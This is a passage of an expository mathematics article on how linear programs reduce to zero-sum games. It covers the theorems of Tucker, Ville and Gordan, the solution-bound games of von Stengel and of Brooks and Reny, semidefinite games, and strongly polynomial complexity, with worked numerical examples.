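The general form of the assumption is a lemma that Albert Tucker published in 1956. For any matrix B, there are lists x and y with x ≥ 0, Bx = 0 and yᵀB ≥ 0, such that the last entry of x or of yᵀB is positive. Tucker derived Farkas' lemma from it, and von Stengel shows that the reverse derivation is just as short. By Farkas' lemma for equations, either some nonnegative combination of the other columns of B equals minus the last column, or some y makes the last entry of yᵀB positive and the others nonnegative. In the first case, we add a final entry 1 to the weights of the combination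 to get x, and set y = 0. In the second, we keep this y and set x = 0. The two lemmas are therefore equally strong, and the minimax theorem adds little to a proof that starts from either one.

### Homogeneous systems

The difficulty comes from nonzero numbers on the right side of the constraints. A system with only zeros on the right, such as Bx = 0 or Bx ≤ 0, is homogeneous, so every positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. We can scale any nonnegative solution other than 0 so that its entries add up to 1, which makes it a mixed strategy. Searching only the simplex, the set of mixed strategies, is therefore enough to find out whether such a solution exists.

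Multiplying a solution of Ax ≤ b by a positive number may not give another solution. For example, x = 1 satisfies x ≤ 1, but x = 2 does not. Dantzig's extra unknown t makes the system homogeneous, as Ax ≤ tb. Dividing by t recovers a solution of the original system, but only if t > 0. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at least one of the unknowns is positive, but it may not be t. In the earlier example, all the weight went to x₁, so t was 0.

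Adler suggests that this is why nobody had derived Farkas' lemma directly from the homogeneous theorems, although many publications had derived those theorems from the lemma. A sound derivation has to control each unknown separately.

### From the minimax theorem to duality

Adler derived linear programming duality from the minimax theorem in 2013, and von Stengel later shortened the hardest step. The derivation uses theorems of Ville, Gordan and Tucker as intermediate steps, each about an arbitrary matrix B.

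**Ville's theorem.** Exactly one of the following is true:

- some x ≥ 0 other than 0 has Bx ≤ 0,
- some y ≥ 0 has yᵀB > 0, meaning that every entry is positive.

The two statements cannot both be true, because yᵀBx would have to be both positive and at most 0. To show that one of them is true, we treat B as a payoff matrix with value v. If v ≤ 0, the column player's optimal strategy x has Bx ≤ 0. If v > 0, the row player's optimal strategy y earns at least v against every column, so yᵀB > 0. The running game, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), has value 1/2, and y = (1/2, 1/2) gives yᵀB = (1/2, 1/2). If we subtract 1 from every entry, the value is −1/2, and x = (3/8, 5/8) gives Bx = (−1/2, −1/2).

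Ville's theorem is almost a restatement of the minimax theorem. To recover the minimax theorem, we subtract the max-min value u from every entry of a payoff matrix. The row player then cannot guarantee a positive amount, so the second alternative is false. The first must therefore be true, and it gives a column strategy that limits her to at most 0 in the new game and at most u in the original. Adler notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern used Ville's theorem as the main step of their proof.

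**Gordan's theorem.** Paul Gordan, a German mathematician, published this result in 1873. Exactly one of the following is true:

- some x ≥ 0 other than 0 has Bx = 0,
- some y, with entries of any sign, has yᵀB > 0.

We can write Bx = 0 as the two conditions Bx ≤ 0 and −Bx ≤ 0, and apply Ville's theorem to the matrix with B on top of −B. If no nonzero x ≥ 0 satisfies both conditions, there are nonnegative lists y′ and y″ with y′ᵀB − y″ᵀB > 0, so y = y′ − y″ satisfies yᵀB > 0. Geometrically, either some weighted average of the columns of B is the origin, or all the columns lie strictly on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

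Gordan's theorem alone does not close Dantzig's gap. Take the limit x₂ ≤ 1 from the example, with s for the unused amount, and make it homogeneous:

x₂ + s − t = 0.

The unknowns are (x₁, x₂, s, t), and B has the single row (0, 1, 1, −1). The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) is a nonzero solution of the kind described in Gordan's theorem, but it has t = 0.

By Tucker's theorem, there are a list x ≥ 0 with Bx = 0 and a list y with yᵀB ≥ 0 such that, for every column of B, the corresponding entry of x or yᵀB is positive. Tucker's lemma is the same claim for a single column.

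Matching entries of x and yᵀB can never both be positive, because none of their products is negative and the products add up to yᵀBx = 0. So the theorem divides the columns into those where x is positive and those where yᵀB is positive. For the row (0, 1, 1, −1), the solution x = (1, 1, 1, 2) is positive everywhere, and y = 0. Dividing by t = 2 gives the feasible plan (1/2, 1/2). If the limit is x₂ ≤ −1 instead, the row becomes (0, 1, 1, 1), and only x₁ can be positive. Then x = (1, 0, 0, 0), and y = 1 gives yᵀB = (0, 1, 1, 1).

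To prove the theorem, let S be the set of columns whose unknown is positive in at least one nonnegative solution of Bx = 0, and let J be the set of the other columns. For each column in S, we choose a nonnegative solution in which its unknown is positive. The sum of these solutions, x̃, also solves the system, and it is positive on S and 0 on J. We still need a y for which yᵀB is 0 on S and positive on J. If J is empty, y = 0 works.

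We can ignore the requirement that the unknowns in S be nonnegative, because if a solution has negative entries only in S, adding a large enough multiple of x̃ makes them positive and the equations still hold. So we can eliminate the unknowns in S by solving some of the equations for them and substituting the results into the others. The remaining equations contain only the unknowns in J, and we write them as Hx = 0.

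Suppose Hx = 0 had a nonnegative solution other than 0. We could then calculate the unknowns in S from the equations we solved for them, and add a large multiple of x̃ to get a nonnegative solution of Bx = 0 with a positive unknown in J. This contradicts the definition of J. (For the same reason, some equations must remain if J is not empty.) So by Gordan's theorem, some list w satisfies wᵀH > 0. Each row of H comes from a combination of the original equations in which the unknowns in S cancel, so the weights w on the rows of H give weights y on the original equations, with yᵀB equal to 0 on S and to wᵀH on J.

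Farkas' lemma follows from Tucker's theorem applied to the system Ax + s − tb = 0, whose matrix is B = [A I −b]. The theorem gives a nonnegative solution (x, s, t) and a vector y with yᵀB ≥ 0, which means that Aᵀy ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and bᵀy ≤ 0. It also guarantees that t or −bᵀy is positive. If t is positive, x/t is a nonnegative solution of Ax ≤ b. If t is 0, then bᵀy < 0 and y is a certificate of infeasibility. Strong duality then follows by the argument in the section on linear programs without solutions.

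So the minimax theorem proves strong duality, but the derivation uses it only in the first step. Most of the rest is the elimination in Tucker's theorem. Von Stengel remarks that the derivation seems to require quite a bit of linear algebra. It is not a practical way to teach duality, because Farkas' lemma has shorter direct proofs, such as the one by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It also does not turn a given program into a single game whose solution either solves the program or shows that it has no optimal solution. Adler, Brooks and Reny, and von Stengel later constructed such games.

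### Strict complementarity

Tucker's theorem also gives more than strong duality. At any pair of optimal solutions x and y, the gap between bᵀy and cᵀx is 0, so

yᵀ(b − Ax) = 0 and (Aᵀy − c)ᵀx = 0.

No term in these sums is negative, so every term is 0. If a limit has a positive weight, the plan uses it up. If the plan uses a variable, the weighted limits equal that variable's coefficient in the objective. Both factors in a term may be 0. An optimal pair of plan and weights is strictly complementary if exactly one factor in every term is positive.

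Von Stengel uses Dantzig's game to show that such a pair exists whenever the program and its dual are feasible. Applying Tucker's theorem to D, with unknowns added for the unused amounts, gives nonnegative lists g and h with Dg ≤ 0 and hᵀD ≥ 0. For every column of D, the corresponding entry of g or of hᵀD is positive. Let z = g + h. Since Dh = −(hᵀD)ᵀ, we have Dz ≤ 0, and in every position either z is positive or Dz is negative. The last entry of Dz can't be negative, because then one of the programs would be infeasible. So t, the last entry of z, is positive, and x/t and y/t are a strictly complementary pair.

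The program that maximises x₁ + x₂ has the optimal plan (3, 2) and the weights (0, 1/5, 1/5). The first limit has 2 units of slack and weight 0. The other two limits have no slack and positive weights, and both variables are positive, so the plan and the weights are strictly complementary.

In the program of maximising x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, the plan (0, 1) is optimal but not strictly complementary with y = 1, because x₁ is 0 and its dual constraint, 0·y ≥ 0, also holds with equality. Every plan (x₁, 1) with x₁ > 0 is strictly complementary with y = 1, and these plans form the half-line of optimal plans without its end point. Von Stengel notes that, in general, strictly complementary solutions lie in the interior of the set of optimal solutions.

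Strict complementarity also stopped von Stengel from extending Loomis's induction to a proof of duality. His example is the game with rows (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), which has value 1. The row player's only optimal strategy is (1/2, 1/2), and all three columns cost the column player exactly 1 against it. In a strictly complementary pair, the column player must therefore play all three with positive probability, for instance 1/3 each. But playing only the first column is also optimal for him, and an induction that starts from that strategy may delete the third column because he never plays it. In the smaller game, with rows (1, 2) and (1, 0), the first column is his only optimal strategy, and a strictly complementary pair requires the row player to choose row 1 with probability above 1/2. In the full game, any such strategy guarantees her less than 1, because the column player can reply with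 the third column.

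## Which game shows whether a linear program has a solution?

In Dantzig's game D, an optimal strategy with t = 0 may give no information about the linear program. Adler published a game that fixes this problem in 2013. Brooks and Reny found another about a decade later, as did von Stengel. All these games limit the total size of the program's variables, so that a player can express any plan within the limit as a list of probabilities. The limit is large enough that every solvable program has a solution within it.

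### A bound that keeps at least one solution

A program's set of optimal plans may be unbounded. For example, when we maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, the plans (x₁, 1) are all optimal. A limit on the plans may exclude most of the optimal ones as long as it keeps one.

Optimal solutions of a program and its dual are lists x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 with Ax ≤ b, Aᵀy ≥ c and bᵀy ≤ cᵀx. These conditions may contradict each other, so von Stengel loosens all of them by the same amount w ≥ 0:

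- (Ax)ᵢ ≤ bᵢ + w for every limit i,
- (Aᵀy)ⱼ ≥ cⱼ − w for every variable j,
- bᵀy ≤ cᵀx + w.

Finding the smallest such w is a linear program. It is feasible because x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy the conditions if w is large enough, and it is bounded because w cannot fall below 0. It therefore has a basic optimal solution (x\*, y\*, w\*). If w\* = 0, then x\* and y\* solve the original program and its dual. If w\* is positive, no pair solves them.

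A linear program has only finitely many basic solutions, so we can pick a number M that exceeds the sum of the entries of x and y by at least 1 in every one of them. In particular, M ≥ Z + 1, where Z is the sum of the entries of x\* and y\*. We call such an M a solution bound. If the data are rational, we can calculate a solution bound without solving the program.

For maximising x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, the basic solution is x = (0, 1) and y = 1, so Z = 2 and M = 3 is enough. For the program with optimal plan (3, 2) and weights (0, 1/5, 1/5), Z = 5.4 and M = 6.4 is enough.

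### Dantzig's game with one more row

Von Stengel's game is D with an extra row:

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |
| **extra** | 1 … 1 | 1 … 1 | −M |

The extra row puts the column player at a disadvantage if he gives t too little probability. If he plays t with probability 0, the extra row gives the row player a payoff of 1. The value v of this game is never negative, because the row player can ignore the extra row and play an optimal strategy of D. By von Stengel's theorem, there are two possible cases.

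- If v = 0, every optimal strategy (y, x, t) of the column player has t > 0, and x/t and y/t are optimal solutions of the program and its dual.
- If v > 0, every optimal strategy of the row player contains an unbounded direction (x, y), which proves that the program or its dual is infeasible.

When v = 0, the extra row's payoff against the column player's strategy is at most 0, so (1 − t) − Mt ≤ 0 and t is at least 1/(M + 1). The other rows then give the conditions for optimal solutions, as in Dantzig's proof.

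Von Stengel found the second part surprisingly hard to prove without strong duality, and he says Adler helped him greatly. The proof below rearranges his steps. Let v be positive, and let the row player's optimal strategy be (y, x, r, s), where r is the probability of row t and s is the probability of the extra row.

First, s ≥ v. If s were less than v, her other rows would earn a positive amount against every column. Scaling their probabilities to sum to 1 would then guarantee her a positive amount in D, which is impossible because D has value 0. Also, s < 1, because the extra row alone earns −M against column t.

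To show that s ≤ v, we need the column player's optimal strategy. Since she plays the extra row, it earns exactly v against him, so 1 − t − Mt = v and t = (1 − v)/(M + 1). This is positive, because v ≤ s < 1. His strategy holds every other row to v as well, so x/t and y/t satisfy the loosened conditions with w = v/t. Hence

w\* ≤ v(M + 1)/(1 − v).

Now let him reply with probabilities proportional to y\*, x\* and 1. If we multiply all payoffs by Z + 1, each of her rows from D earns at most w\*, and the extra row earns Z − M. She is guaranteed v, so

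v(Z + 1) ≤ (1 − s)w\* − s(M − Z).

If s were greater than v, the right side would be less than v(M + 1) − v(M − Z), which equals v(Z + 1). That is impossible, so s = v. The same inequality now gives w\* ≥ v(M + 1)/(1 − v), so the two sides are equal.

With s = v, the extra row contributes exactly v against the columns y and x, and −vM against t. Her other rows must supply the rest of her guarantee:

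Ax ≤ rb, Aᵀy ≥ rc and cᵀx − bᵀy ≥ v(M + 1) > 0.

If r were positive, x/r and y/r would be feasible and violate weak duality. So r = 0, and (x, y) is an unbounded direction.

Strong duality follows, because if the program and its dual are both feasible, there is no unbounded direction. Then v = 0, and the column player's strategy gives optimal solutions to both, with equal values.

### Reading the answer from the game

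To maximise x subject to x ≤ −1, we have to loosen the limit by at least 1. The smallest w is therefore 1, at x = 0 and y = 0, and M = 1 is large enough. The game is:

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **extra** | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the row player chooses row y with probability 2/3 and the extra row with probability 1/3, she earns 1/3, 1 and 1/3 against the three columns. If the column player chooses column y with probability 2/3 and column t with probability 1/3, the rows earn 1/3, −1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. So the value is 1/3, and because it is positive, the program or its dual is infeasible. The row player's weight y = 2/3 proves that the program is infeasible by Farkas' lemma, since Aᵀy = 2/3 and bᵀy = −2/3. The formula for w\* gives (1/3 × 2)/(2/3) = 1, the amount by which we had to loosen the limit.

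Dantzig's game would also have solved this example. The extra row matters for the three programs that maximise x₂ and have an idle variable x₁. In D, always playing x₁ is optimal for all three and doesn't show whether they have solutions. In von Stengel's game, that strategy is no longer optimal for the column player.

| Limit | M | Value | Optimal strategy | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
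| x₂ ≤ 1 | 3 | 0 | Column player: (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | Optimal plan (1, 1), dual solution 1 |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1/3 | Row player: 2/3 on x₂, 1/3 on the extra row | The dual is infeasible |
| x₂ ≤ −1 | 1 | 1/3 | Row player: 2/3 on y, 1/3 on the extra row | The program is infeasible |

In the first program, the column player's other optimal strategies correspond to the plans (x₁, 1) with x₁ between 0 and 1. The bound M = 3 excludes the rest of the half-line.

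In the doubly infeasible example, we maximise 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2. The smallest loosening is 1/2, at x = (3/2, 0) and y = (3/2, 0), so M = 4 is enough and the value is 1/11. The row player plays the extra row with probability 1/11 and divides the other 10/11 in the same proportions as an optimal strategy of D, so her strategy proves the same thing as that one.

If M is too small, the game gives false results. The program that maximises x subject to x ≤ 1 has Z = 2, so M should be at least 3. With M = 1 the game's value is 1/9, and we would wrongly conclude that the program has no solution. The error is visible in the row player's strategy, which puts 2/9 on row t, where an unbounded direction requires r = 0.

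### Brooks and Reny's game

Brooks and Reny start from a contest between two adversaries. One tries to exhibit optimal solutions, and the other tries to prove that there are none. The column player has a fixed budget α, which he divides among the variables of the program and its dual, and he may leave some of it unspent. If he plays the mixed strategy (x, y, z), his proposal is X = αx and Y = αy, and z is the unspent share. The row player picks one condition, and he pays her the amount by which his proposal violates it:

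- cⱼ − (AᵀY)ⱼ for the dual condition of variable j,
- (AX)ᵢ − bᵢ for limit i,
- bᵀY − cᵀX for the comparison of the two objectives.

If the proposal meets the condition with room to spare, the amount is negative and she pays him. Since his probabilities add up to 1, we can write these payoffs as a matrix, with c or −b added to every column of a block:

| P | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | c | c − αAᵀ | c |
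| **y** | αA − b | −b | −b |
| **z** | −αcᵀ | αbᵀ | 0 |

The budget α must be larger than the sum of all the unknowns (x, y, w and the unused amounts) in every basic solution of the loosened conditions. For the program of maximising x subject to x ≤ 1, the largest such sum is 6, so we can take α = 7. The column player's only optimal strategy is then (1/7, 1/7, 5/7), which means proposing X = 1 and Y = 1 and leaving five sevenths of the budget unspent. No condition is violated, and the value is 0. If the limit is instead x ≤ −1 and α = 3, the value is 1, and the row player always picks the limit. In general, the value of P is w\*, because the column player minimises the largest violation.

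The proof starts with an equilibrium of P and its value v. If v ≤ 0, the column player's proposal satisfies every condition, so X and Y are optimal by weak duality.

Suppose v > 0 and let (x, y, z) be the row player's strategy. Against column z she receives cᵀx − bᵀy, which equals v if that column is one of the column player's best replies. She must receive at least v against the other columns, so Ax ≤ zb and Aᵀy ≥ zc. As in von Stengel's proof, a positive z would contradict weak duality, so z = 0 and (x, y) is an unbounded direction.

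We still have to show that leaving budget unspent is one of his best replies, since his equilibrium strategy may spend it all. Brooks and Reny replace his proposal with another whose largest violation is no greater. Every condition that was among the most violated before must still be among them. Of all such proposals, they choose one with the fewest positive unknowns. This proposal is basic because otherwise we could shift it until another unknown reached 0, as in the argument that led to basic solutions of a linear program. By the choice of α, it uses less than the whole budget, so it gives column z a positive probability. The row player uses only conditions with the largest violation, so she earns no more against the new proposal than before. The new proposal is therefore a best reply, and so is every column it uses, including z.

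Brooks and Reny explain why a smaller bound, covering only the solutions of the original conditions, is not enough. Suppose we look for any x ≥ 0 with −x ≤ −2 and x ≤ 1, with 0 as the objective. These conditions have no solution, so a bound on their solutions would allow any α, even 1. With α = 1, the column player proposes X = 1, which violates the first limit by 1, and the row player always picks that limit. The value is 1, which correctly shows that there is no solution, but the row player's strategy y = (1, 0) is not a certificate because Aᵀy = −1. With α = 2, the column player can propose X = 3/2, which violates both limits by 1/2. The row player then has to weight the limits equally, and y = (1/2, 1/2) is a certificate, with Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1/2.

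### How the constructions differ

To build a single game, Adler first combines the program and its dual into one system that requires feasible x and y with bᵀy ≤ cᵀx. He writes the system as equations in nonnegative unknowns and adds an equation requiring these unknowns and one new one to sum to a large number β. Then he applies a version of Dantzig's game to the result. An uninformative strategy would have to contain nonnegative unknowns, not all 0, that solve the same equations with zeros on the right. No such strategy exists, because the added equation would then force those unknowns to sum to 0.

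This game solves every linear program that has a solution, but it doesn't prove strong duality. If the merged system has no solution, we need strong duality to conclude that the program has no optimal plan, because otherwise the program and its dual might both have optimal solutions with different values. Adler therefore proves duality separately, using Tucker's theorem. The games of von Stengel and of Brooks and Reny avoid this problem because a positive value gives an unbounded direction, which proves directly that one of the two programs is infeasible.

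Von Stengel points out that P multiplies every entry of A by the large number α and fills the blocks that are zero in D, while his own game uses the large number once and keeps the zeros. Brooks and Reny suggest that P permits the shortest self-contained proof. Both points seem right. P is easier to understand because each payoff is the violation of a condition, and von Stengel's matrix is better suited to calculation.

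Adler and colleagues raise a different objection, that turning a game into a linear program gives each player a separate problem, but the reductions from linear programs to games lose this division. In Dantzig's game each player chooses both a plan and a list of dual weights, and in P the column player proposes both.

If every entry of b and c is positive, a much smaller game can be used. Its payoff matrix is A with each entry divided by the matching entries of b and c. For our program of maximising x₁ + x₂, with b = (1, 15, 10) and c = (1, 1), the rows are (−1, 1), (1/15, 2/5) and (2/5, −1/10). The column player's optimal strategy is (3/5, 2/5) and the row player's is (0, 3/5, 2/5). Both guarantee 1/5, which is the value of the game and the reciprocal of the program's optimal value, 5. Dividing the column player's strategy by 1/5 gives the plan (3, 2). Dividing the row player's strategy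 by 1/5 and then by the entries of b gives the weights (0, 1/5, 1/5). As with the short form of a game, a value of 0 or less means that the program is unbounded.

The idea goes back to a 1953 paper by von Neumann on the assignment problem, which is to find the most valuable way to match, for example, workers with jobs. In his game, one player secretly picks a worker–job pair, and the other names a worker or a job. If the pair includes that worker or job, the first player pays the second the reciprocal of the pair's value. Adler and colleagues extend the approach to programs with arbitrary b and c if no entry of A is negative. They leave the general case open.

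### Does every linear program have a "solution"?

Brooks and Reny propose calling a pair (x, y) a solution of a linear program and its dual if it consists of optimal solutions with equal values or if it is an unbounded direction. Under this broader definition, every linear program has a solution, just as every matrix game does, and each kind of problem can be converted into the other so that any solution of the new problem yields a solution of the original.

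The proposal has mathematical content because its claim that one of the two kinds of pair always exists is a theorem, slightly stronger than strong duality. The theorem matches what solving the games produces, and the proposal also makes the conversion symmetric. But an unbounded direction still doesn't give a production plan to someone who needs one.

An unbounded direction also may not show whether both programs are infeasible or only one. Two further games settle this. In the first, we replace c with zeros, which makes the dual feasible because y = 0 satisfies it. The new program then has optimal solutions exactly when the original one is feasible. In the second, we replace b with zeros to test the dual in the same way.

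### Semidefinite programs

The same repair works only partly for semidefinite programs, a larger class of problems. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite if uᵀXu ≥ 0 for every vector u. A diagonal matrix meets this condition if none of its entries is negative, and a symmetric two-by-two matrix meets it if its diagonal entries are nonnegative and x₁₁x₂₂ ≥ x₁₂². A semidefinite program optimises a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices under linear constraints. It is an ordinary linear program when all its matrices are diagonal.

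In a semidefinite game, each player chooses a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The diagonal matrices among these are ordinary mixed strategies. Both players always have optimal strategies because the set of choices is compact and convex.

Semidefinite programs can fail in two ways that linear programs cannot. The first is that the best value may not be attained. Suppose we minimise x₁₁ over 2×2 positive semidefinite matrices with x₁₂ ≥ 1. Then x₁₁ is at least 1/x₂₂, so it can be as close to 0 as we like but never 0. The proof that a bounded linear program has a best plan compared finitely many basic solutions, but the set of positive semidefinite matrices has a curved boundary, so a semidefinite program may have infinitely many candidates.

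The second failure is a duality gap, in which the primal and dual optimal values differ. Dimou's example minimises x₂₂ + x₃₃ over 3×3 positive semidefinite matrices, subject to x₃₃ − 2x₁₂ ≥ 1 and x₂₂ ≤ 0. The second constraint forces x₂₂ to be 0, so x₁₂ must also be 0. Then x₃₃ is at least 1, and the minimum is 1. The dual maximises a variable y₁ that its constraints force to be 0, so the maximum is 0.

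*Semidefinite games* (2022) contains a semidefinite version of Dantzig's game, with the same gap as the original. *On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* closes the gap as far as possible by adding von Stengel's extra row, which lets the first player earn the sum of the diagonal entries of X and the entries of y, minus M times t. The new game has value 0 exactly when the program and its dual attain equal optimal values. In that case, the second player's optimal strategy contains both solutions.

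When the value is positive, the theorem also requires the program or its dual to have a strictly unbounded direction. For a minimisation program, this is a positive semidefinite matrix W along which the objective falls and the left side of every "at least" constraint rises. Under this condition, every optimal strategy of the first player contains an unbounded direction.

If both programs have a strictly feasible point, their optimal values are equal and attained. In the primal, a feasible point X is strictly feasible if uᵀXu > 0 for every nonzero u, and the dual has a corresponding strict condition. Almost all feasible programs satisfy this requirement, known as Slater's condition.

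In the duality-gap example, the game's value is positive, which correctly shows that no pair of solutions has equal values. But the first player's strategy yields no unbounded direction, because both programs are feasible and so none exists. The argument fails at the choice of M. If we loosen all the conditions by any ε > 0, the matrix with x₁₁ = 1/ε, x₁₂ = −1, x₂₂ = ε and zeros elsewhere satisfies them together with y = 0. The loosening can therefore be made arbitrarily small but never 0. As ε shrinks, x₁₁ grows without limit, so no M is large enough.

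The game can still give a useful answer when a program fails the condition. For example, if we minimise −2x₁₂ over 2×2 positive semidefinite matrices subject to −x₁₁ ≥ 1, both the program and its dual are infeasible, and neither has a strictly unbounded direction. With M = 1, the value of the game is 1/3. The first player puts 2/3 on the limit and 1/3 on the extra strategy, as in the linear program with x ≤ −1. The weight on the limit proves that the program is infeasible.

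## How hard are games and linear programs to solve?

Converting a linear program into a game helps only if the conversion takes less work than solving the program directly. One measure of this work counts the digits in the data as part of the problem's size, and the other counts only the problem's dimensions.

### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. For a linear program, the length is the total number of digits in A, b and c. Two programs with the same numbers of variables and limits may therefore take different numbers of steps if one has more digits.

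An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is at most a fixed power of the number of entries in the input, however many digits those entries have. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) also require that the numbers in the calculation not become too long, in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*. Starting with 2 and squaring each result in turn, 30 times in all, takes only 30 multiplications but produces a number with more than 300 million digits.

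Fourier–Motzkin elimination and comparing all basic solutions take a number of operations that depends only on the dimensions, but this number grows faster than any polynomial. Repeated play is not a polynomial-time method either, because each further correct digit may take a hundred times as many rounds.

The first polynomial-time methods for linear programming were Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 and the interior-point methods that Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984. With both, the number of steps grows with the number of digits in the data. For example, to maximise x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, an interior-point method can add μ(ln x + ln(1 − x)) to the objective, which keeps x away from both ends, and then shrink μ. The new objective is largest at x = 0.618 for μ = 1, 0.910 for μ = 0.1 and 0.990 for μ = 0.01. These points lie on a curve called the central path, which leads to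 the optimal plan, x = 1. The method has to get close enough to the end of the path to identify the exact answer, and it may have to get much closer when the numbers in the data are longer.

### One game with a very large number

Adler accepted only strongly polynomial reductions from linear programs to games. Linear programs with rational data already had polynomial-time algorithms, so a reduction that merely ran in polynomial time could solve the program itself and produce a trivial game that encodes the answer.

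His single game represents a program and its dual as m equations Ax = b in n nonnegative unknowns whose sum is at most β. The game has just over m + n rows and columns, and the remaining question is how large β must be.

A solvable system has a basic solution, in which at most m unknowns are positive. By Cramer's rule, each of them is a quotient of two determinants of m × m matrices, whose columns come from A and b. If the data are integers, the denominator is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The numerator is at most the product of the lengths of its columns, and each column has length at most √m·θ, where θ is the largest absolute value in the data. So it is enough to take

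β = m(√m·θ)ᵐ + 1.

The same calculation gives the solution bound M for von Stengel's game. For a program with m limits and n variables, the loosened conditions behind M are k = m + n + 1 inequalities, so M = k(√k·θ)ᵏ + 1 is large enough for any integer data. For the program that maximises x₁ + x₂ under three limits, k = 6 and θ = 15, so the formula gives M = 14,762,250,001, although 6.4 would be large enough.

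M grows exponentially with the dimensions, but its number of digits grows only a little faster than k times the number of digits in θ. With 500 limits, 499 variables and entries of up to a million, M has 7,504 digits, while the data may have more than a million digits in total. Repeated squaring produces M with few multiplications, so the reduction is strongly polynomial. The reduction also works for rational data, because multiplying A, b and c by the same common denominator gives integers and leaves the optimal solutions unchanged.

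With arbitrary real numbers, the denominator can be close to 0. Consider maximising x₁ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + 1.001x₂ ≤ 0. No coefficient is larger than 1.001, but the optimal plan is (1001, 1000). The coefficients of the two constraints are almost opposite, so their determinant is only 0.001. If we replace 1.001 with 1 + ε, the best x₁ is 1 + 1/ε. We can read ε off the data here, but a large program has exponentially many determinants, and Adler wrote that nobody knew a strongly polynomial way to find a positive lower bound for the nonzero ones. Such a bound is available for algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, such as √2. His single-game reduction is therefore strongly polynomial for rational and algebraic data, but not for all real data. The games of von Stengel and of Brooks and Reny depend on the same kind of bound.

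### Several games without a bound

Adler's other reduction works for real data, but it may have to solve up to n games, one after another. Each is a version of Dantzig's game, and solving it gives either a solution of Ax = b with x ≥ 0, a certificate that none exists, or a nonzero vector x̃ ≥ 0 with Ax̃ = 0. The reduction needs another game only in the last case.

As in the proof of Tucker's theorem, we can ignore the sign conditions on the unknowns that are positive in the list x̃ and eliminate these unknowns. We then solve the game of the smaller system that remains.

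Take the equations

- x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 1
- 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = −1

with all three unknowns nonnegative. Suppose the game yields x̃ = (1/2, 1/2, 0), which solves the equations with zeros on the right but tells us nothing about the original ones. We drop the sign conditions on x₁ and x₂ and subtract twice the first equation from the second, which leaves −x₃ = −3. The next game therefore has only x₃ to find, and gives x₃ = 3. Choosing x₂ = 0 makes x₁ = −2, so we add 4x̃ = (2, 2, 0) and obtain the solution (0, 2, 3). If the right side of the second equation were 3 instead of −1, the smaller system would be −x₃ = 1. This has no nonnegative solution, and its certificate translates back into one for the original system.

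Every uninformative answer removes at least one unknown, so after at most n games the system is solved or proved infeasible. The steps between games are ordinary elimination, which takes polynomially many operations in the dimensions. If the data are rational, the numbers also stay short enough for these steps to take polynomial time. The reduction doesn't require a bound on the size of a solution.

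Adler observed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for zero-sum games with real payoffs would yield one for all linear programs with real data. The converse holds because a zero-sum game can be written as a linear program of about the same size. So either both problems have a strongly polynomial algorithm or neither does.

### The assignment problem

For some linear programs, the conversion needs neither a bound nor repeated games. The oldest example is von Neumann's game for the assignment problem. Suppose two workers and two jobs have the following values:

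| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 4 |

The column player hides in a pair, the row player names a worker or a job, and the payoffs for a hit are the reciprocals of the values:

| | Pair (1, 1) | Pair (1, 2) | Pair (2, 1) | Pair (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker 1** | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worker 2** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Job 1** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
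| **Job 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The best assignment gives each worker the job with the same number, for a total of 7. The column player should hide in the pair (1, 1) with probability 3/7 and in (2, 2) with probability 4/7. He loses less when found in a more valuable pair, so he can hide there more often. Against this strategy, the row player earns 1/7 on average, whichever worker or job she names. She should name worker 1, worker 2, job 1 and job 2 with probabilities 2/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 1/7. She then earns an average of 1/7 against the pairs in the best assignment, 3/7 against (1, 2) and 2/7 against (2, 1). The value of the game is therefore 1/7, the reciprocal of the best total. Multiplying her probabilities by 7 gives the dual weights 2, 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 7, and the weights of the worker and job in each pair add up to at least that pair's value.

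With 100 workers and 100 jobs, the matrix has 200 rows and 10,000 columns, one column for each worker-job pair. The construction takes one division per pair and also works when the values are real numbers.

The extension by Adler and colleagues to any program with positive b and c takes just as little computation, since it only rescales the entries of A. The value of the resulting game also distinguishes between unbounded programs. Maximising x subject to −x ≤ 1 gives a game with the single entry −1, and maximising x subject to 0·x ≤ 1 gives a game with the single entry 0. Both programs are unbounded, but raising the coefficient in the second from 0 to 0.01 gives it an optimal plan, x = 100, whereas we would have to raise the coefficient in the first by more than 1. Adler and colleagues suggest interpreting the value of the game as a degree of infeasibility.

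### The search for a strongly polynomial algorithm

In 1983 Nimrod Megiddo gave a strongly polynomial method for finding a feasible point when every constraint contains at most two variables. In 1998 Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century included the question of whether linear programming in general has a strongly polynomial algorithm.

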